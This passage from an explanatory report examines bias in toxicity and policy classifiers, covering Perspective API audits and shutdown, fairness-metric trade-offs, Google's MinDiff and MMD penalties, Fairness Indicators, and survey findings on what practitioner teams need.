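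The audit also suggests that the work on identity terms had some lasting effect. The researchers read a sample of each service's false positives to find the causes. Neutral statements that named a group made up 6% of Perspective's false positives, compared with 15% to 27% for the other four services. Slurs in harmless comments made up 23% of Perspective's, the highest share of the five. These are shares of each service's errors, so they don't measure how common each fault was overall. Even so, when the researchers swapped identity words in Jigsaw's own template sentences, every service, including Perspective, still scored the versions about LGBTQIA+ people as more hateful on average.

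Google's other service, the Natural Language API, did far worse. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, though half of the 400 were harmless. In 2021 Doshi had set a goal of spreading fairness methods from team to team, but this result shows that a remedy in one Google product did not ensure good results in another.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. The research they cite found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs (those that members of the targeted group use among themselves). It rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. It also missed much of the hate aimed at marginalised groups. They caution that Jigsaw published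 more about its model than its competitors did, so the volume of criticism doesn't prove that Perspective was worse.

VentureBeat describes a test by researchers at Oxford and other institutions in which Perspective correctly classified only 16% to 18% of comments that quoted or referred to hate speech in order to denounce it.

Scores on template sentences can improve while all these faults remain, because the templates contain none of the features that cause them. They use standard English, name the group with a word from a fixed list, and are openly abusive when toxic. A model can therefore learn that "gay" is harmless in a plain sentence and still wrongly rate a dialect or a reclaimed slur as toxic. The harmless examples that Jigsaw added could reduce false positives for the listed words, but they could not teach the model to recognise a coded insult.

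Jigsaw's tests grouped comments by the identity they mention, so they could miss bias against a dialect, which affects people because of how they write, even if they mention no identity. To find this bias, a team would have to group the comments by dialect or author. It might also have to examine the raters, who may misjudge a dialect they don't speak. When Fortune (2019) asked Jigsaw about research on racial bias in raters' labels, a spokesperson did not say where its raters came from, but said that the company was paying attention to context when structuring its data.

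### The end of the service

Google is closing Perspective API after 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to changes in AI capabilities, lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and its own shift to new challenges. Jigsaw is not offering customers direct help with moving to another service.

After the closure, outsiders will be unable to recheck Google's claims about Perspective by submitting their own sentences. Results were already hard to compare over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a log of its changes. The 2026 review cites a study that rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version of the service and found that 49% fewer were rated toxic than before.

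The reviewers released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve some of the evidence. Researchers can use these scores to recalculate error rates for new slices or thresholds, but they cannot run a counterfactual test on a sentence that isn't in the archive. They also cannot measure how much version 6 improved on version 1, because the archive is a late snapshot. The reviewers have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and rating guidelines, which would make both analyses possible.

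## Choosing between fairness metrics, and a test on a live classifier

A team that has measured its model's errors for each group must still choose which measures should match across groups, because it usually can't make them all match at once. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 comments from each of two groups, and 100 of group A's comments and 300 of group B's are harmful. In both groups, the filter catches 80% of the harmful comments and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

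| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments that the filter flagged | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Harmless comments that the filter flagged | 90 of 900 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| All comments that the filter flagged | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 310 of 1,000 (31%) |
| Flags that were right | 80 of 170 (47%) | 240 of 310 (77%) |

The filter satisfies equality of opportunity whichever kind of error the team cares about. But it flags B's comments nearly twice as often as A's, which violates demographic parity. A flagged comment from B is also probably harmful, while one from A is slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful. For yes-or-no decisions, this difference is equivalent to a calibration failure.

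Correcting either difference would make the error rates unequal. A has only 100 harmful comments, so flagging 310 of its comments would mean flagging at least 210 harmless ones, a false positive rate of at least 23%. To make flags as reliable in A as in B while still catching 80 harmful comments, the filter could flag only about 23 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 2.6%, compared with B's 10%.

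### The impossibility result

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such conflicts are almost unavoidable. Their theorem is about scores, so the flags above only illustrate it. It concerns three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the items in a group that receive a score of 0.3, 30% are harmful, and likewise for every other score.
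- Balance for the negative class: harmless items have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: harmful items have the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same share of harmful items. A little algebra shows why. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its share of harmful items, which is 0.1 in A and 0.3 in B. Let x be the average score of harmless comments and y that of harmful ones. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so:

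- in group A, 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.1, which gives x = (1 − y)/9
- in group B, 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3, which gives x = 3(1 − y)/7

Both equations hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, meaning prediction is perfect. If the groups had the same share of harmful comments, the two equations would be identical and there would be no conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the shares are nearly equal, so accepting approximate fairness does little to resolve the conflict.

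The theorem applies to human judges as well as algorithms. It also helps explain the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Critics found that it wrongly rated African-American defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its defenders replied that its scores were calibrated for both groups, and both findings can be true.

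A team can still keep calibration and one of the balance conditions. If harmless comments averaged 0.05 in both groups, calibrated scores for harmful comments would have to average 0.55 in A and 0.88 in B, and the filter would probably miss a larger share of A's harmful comments than of B's. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend which condition to give up. The choice depends on who is harmed by each kind of error.

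### Why Google compared false positive rates

Google faced this choice with a classifier it was already using in a product. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which Doshi co-authored, describes the case without naming the product. The classifier estimated whether an item broke one of the product's policies, and Google acted against items whose scores passed a threshold. Several people rated each item in a small sample, and the researchers treated the average rating as the truth.

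They chose to compare false positive rates because a false positive penalises a user who has broken no rule. They argued that calibration is an important mathematical property but does not reflect what users experience. They also saw a problem with demographic parity, which ignores that groups may break the policy at different rates.

False negative rates were generally lower for the groups of concern than for the majority, though the data were sparse. Together with the higher false positive rates, this suggests that the classifier was stricter with those groups overall, so reducing their false positives might let more of their harmful items through. The study did not follow up on false negatives, so it did not measure whether this happened.

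Google knew the demographics of only the few users who had volunteered them, so the team couldn't apply a different threshold to each group. It could still use the volunteers' data in training and in offline tests. But people who share such information may differ from those who don't, and there were too few volunteers to check combinations of groups, where *Gender Shades* had found the worst errors.

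### Conditional equality

A group may have a higher false positive rate only because more of its harmless items are hard to judge. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of clearly harmless items and 20% of borderline ones, regardless of which group posted them. Half of group C's harmless items are borderline, compared with a tenth of group D's.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Clear items wrongly flagged | 10 of 500 (2%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
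| Borderline items wrongly flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All harmless items wrongly flagged | 110 of 1,000 (11%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |

C's overall rate is 2.9 times D's, although the classifier treats similar items alike. Beutel and colleagues proposed conditional equality to detect this situation. It requires the false positive rates to match among items that share some feature:

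P(flagged | group, harmless, feature = a) = P(flagged | others, harmless, feature = a), for every value a

A team reduces this to one number by averaging the gap across all values of the feature. It can weight every value equally, or weight each by how common it is in the group of concern. In the invented example, both methods give a gap of zero.

Choosing the feature means judging which differences are acceptable. If a team compared only items with the same use case, the classifier could make many errors on a use case that one group favours and still pass. Beutel and colleagues instead used the average human rating, reasoning that a model may understandably fail on an item that people are unsure about. In Google's data, the group they examined had more harmless items close to the threshold, which explained only part of the gap in false positives.

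The weakness of this choice is that the raters may be biased. If they misread a dialect and rate its harmless comments 0.5 instead of 0.1, those comments count as borderline and the classifier's errors on them look excusable. The ordinary false positive rate would still show the gap. But if the raters rate the comments above the threshold, the comments count as harmful, and neither measure counts flagging them as an error.

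Beutel and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed the raters were unbiased, and that this assumption was hard to check and needed more research. One possible check comes from an engineer working on automated essay marking who was interviewed for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). The engineer suggested rewriting an essay in another group's style without changing its content, slipping it into the pile and seeing whether the human markers scored it differently.

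### What the changes achieved

The researchers changed the classifier in stages and reported each group's false positive rate divided by everyone else's. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. They trained each model ten times and averaged the results.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original linear model | 2.62 | 1.76 |
| Small neural network | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| Network with adversarial training for Group 1 | 1.04 | – |
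| Network with a correlation penalty for Group 1 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| Network with a correlation penalty for each group | – | 1.11 |

The largest single improvement for Group 1 came from replacing the original model with a neural network that had one hidden layer, a change that did not target fairness. The original model could only add up weighted features, while the network could learn more complicated patterns.

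Adversarial training adds a second predictor to the network, trained to predict a user's group from the network's internal representation of a harmless item. The rest of the network is trained to make that prediction fail. If the representation contains no information about the group, the score can't depend on the group. For Group 1, this almost closed the gap and also lowered the false positive rate itself, but training with two opposed objectives was unstable.

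The correlation penalty is simpler. During training, the team adds a term to the quantity that the model tries to minimise:

total loss = prediction error + λ × |correlation between score and group, among harmless items|

The number λ sets the penalty's weight. The method needs no second predictor, and the researchers found training much more stable, with almost the same ratio as before.

Group 2's result is less encouraging. Its ratio fell to 1.11, but its false positive rate did not fall, so the rate for everyone else must have risen. For example, rates of 12.5% for Group 2 and 10% for everyone else could have become 12.5% and 11.3%. Group 2 would not have benefited, and more people outside it would have lost harmless items. The move to a neural network had already raised the rate for Group 2 and for everyone else. Beutel and colleagues said future work should improve accuracy for such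 groups as well as narrow the gap.

The penalty for Group 1 also did little for Group 2, whose ratio went from 1.37 to 1.31. The paper uses 1.37 as the starting ratio in this comparison but gives 1.25 for the neural network elsewhere. A team therefore can't assume that fixing one group's errors will help groups it hasn't examined.

The size of the improvement is hard to judge for two reasons. First, the paper's earlier description of the original model gives ratios of 5.3 for Group 1 and 2.18 for Group 2, without explaining why they differ from the later figures of 2.62 and 1.76. The later figures may reflect a different weighting of the data. Whatever the reason, comparing 5.3 with 1.05 would exaggerate the gain. Second, Google withheld the absolute rates as sensitive, so a ratio of 1.05 could mean 1.05% against 1% or 21% against 20%.

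### From the correlation penalty to MinDiff

In her 2021 talk, Doshi said that Google tried adversarial training on several of its content classifiers and found that it was unstable, did not work in every case and hurt overall performance. *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (Prost and Beutel, 2020) adds that models broke down in training so often that new product teams became wary of the method. Google replaced it with MinDiff, a family of penalties that began with the correlation penalty.

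A correlation of zero guarantees only that the two groups' harmless items have the same average score. Suppose every harmless item in the first group scores 0.3, while in the second group, three quarters of the harmless items score 0.1 and a quarter score 0.9. Both averages are 0.3, so the penalty is zero, but a threshold of 0.7 would wrongly flag none of the first group's harmless items and 25% of the second's.

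Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, therefore replaced correlation with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the whole spread of scores. It works in three steps:

1. Take pairs of harmless items and compute how similar their scores are. One formula that the researchers used is exp(−(difference)²/0.1²), which gives 1 for identical scores, 0.37 for scores 0.1 apart and almost nothing for scores 0.3 apart.
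2. Average the similarities within each group, and also between the groups.
3. Add the two within-group averages and subtract twice the between-group average.

If the two groups' scores have the same distribution, the result is 0. In the example above, the within-group averages are 1 and 0.625, and the between-group average is about 0.014, so the penalty is about 1.6. The penalty falls only if the distributions become more alike.

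The researchers first compared the penalties on a public set of census records, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They measured the gap in false positive rates between men and women. The correlation penalty could reduce the gap from 14 percentage points to 2, but accuracy fell from 85% to 65%. With MMD, the gap fell below 1 point and accuracy stayed above 83%.

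MMD also did better than the correlation penalty on two of Google's own systems. For a recommender, the researchers measured how often it ranked an item that a user clicked above one that the user didn't. The correlation penalty had reduced the gap between groups on this measure by 60%, and MMD removed 65% of the remaining gap, for a total reduction of 86%. In a classifier, the false positive ratio was 5.22 with the correlation penalty and 2.82 with MMD. The researchers reported no loss of overall performance in either system.

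The classifier result is good evidence that MMD is the better penalty, but harmless items from the protected group were still almost three times as likely to be flagged as those from the majority. The result also shows that the correlation penalty's success with Group 1 did not carry over to every model. Prost and Beutel wrote in 2020 that Google had launched improvements to several content moderation classifiers, but gave no error rates for those launches.

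Teams can adapt the penalty to other definitions of fairness. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) describes a version that targets false negatives by comparing harmful items. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) handles more than two groups by matching each group's scores to the overall distribution. Every version still requires a decision about how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, which TensorFlow's *MinDiff overview* leaves to the product owner. Doshi said in 2021 that in some cases Google did not want to use the method at all.

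### Tools for finding the gaps

A team needs to find a gap before it can apply MinDiff, and Fairness Indicators is Google's tool for finding one. As Doshi had promised at I/O, it gives error rates by slice and threshold, with confidence intervals. Xu and Doshi (2019) add in *Fairness Indicators* that a team can include its own metrics. When few users share their demographics, the intervals can be very wide. If a model wrongly flags 3 of 20 harmless items in a slice, the measured rate is 15%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 38%. With 300 of 2,000, the rate would be the same, but the interval would run from about 13% to 17%.

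Clicking on a slice in the chart opens its items in the What-If Tool, where a team can inspect single predictions without writing code. The team can also edit the items behind a suspicious error rate to run counterfactual tests. In *Responsible AI with TensorFlow*, Doshi and Zaldivar (2020) place both tools at the evaluation stage and expect teams to go back and collect more data or retrain the model.

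Xu and Doshi warned that good results, even across slices, do not prove that a system is fair. The error rates are only as accurate as the raters' labels, and the tool can't reveal a gap for a group that the team has not defined as a slice.

Google has not maintained the tools equally well. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the library that contains MinDiff last changed in March 2023, and its owners had archived it by September 2025. (The library also contains a method that in effect turns Doshi's counterfactual test into a training goal.) As of March 2025, RepositoryStats listed the What-If Tool's latest release as October 2021.

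Fairness Indicators was changed more recently, as late as April 2025. But the newest version listed in a February 2026 copy of TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators* is for TensorFlow 2.17. By May 2026 a contributor was already proposing to update TFX, the larger platform the tool fits into, for TensorFlow 2.21. Google may still use all of these methods internally, but an outside team that adopts the MinDiff library will have to maintain the code itself.

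### Whether the tools meet teams' needs

Before Google released Fairness Indicators, Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on machine learning products at 10 companies and surveyed another 267. Their study therefore shows what teams wanted, not how well the tool served them. They recruited partly through teams whose products had attracted press coverage for bias, so their interviewees may have been unusually motivated.

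Some of the requests closely match what Google built. An engineer working on gesture recognition wanted to tag data by characteristics that mattered for fairness, check that each tag had enough examples and compare results across slices. Of the survey respondents who were asked, 66% said that tools for designing such test sets would be very or extremely useful. Of the roughly 70 people who were asked whether their team already had fairness metrics and answered, only 23% said that this described their team very well.

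Teams also have needs that arise before Fairness Indicators can help. Many did not know which groups to examine, and 62% of those asked wanted help with this. One technical director said that for automated essay marking, the relevant distinction might be whether the writer was a native speaker. A team working from a standard list of sensitive characteristics could miss this. Many teams also had no demographic data about individuals, and 70% of those asked wanted ways to test for fairness without it. Fairness Indicators needs labels to form its slices, and even Google had such labels for only a few users of its policy classifier.

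MinDiff changes how a model is trained, but teams more often turn to the data. Among respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data, the most common remedy. Many didn't know whether the data or the model was at fault, and 63% wanted tools to help them decide. A developer of image captioning software described changes that improved the team's measurements but made the product noticeably worse for some users. Error rates by slice would reveal such a side effect only if the team had thought to measure it.

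Time and support were also scarce. Most interviewees said their employers did not generally reward work on fairness, and 36% of survey respondents said their team did not prioritise it at all.
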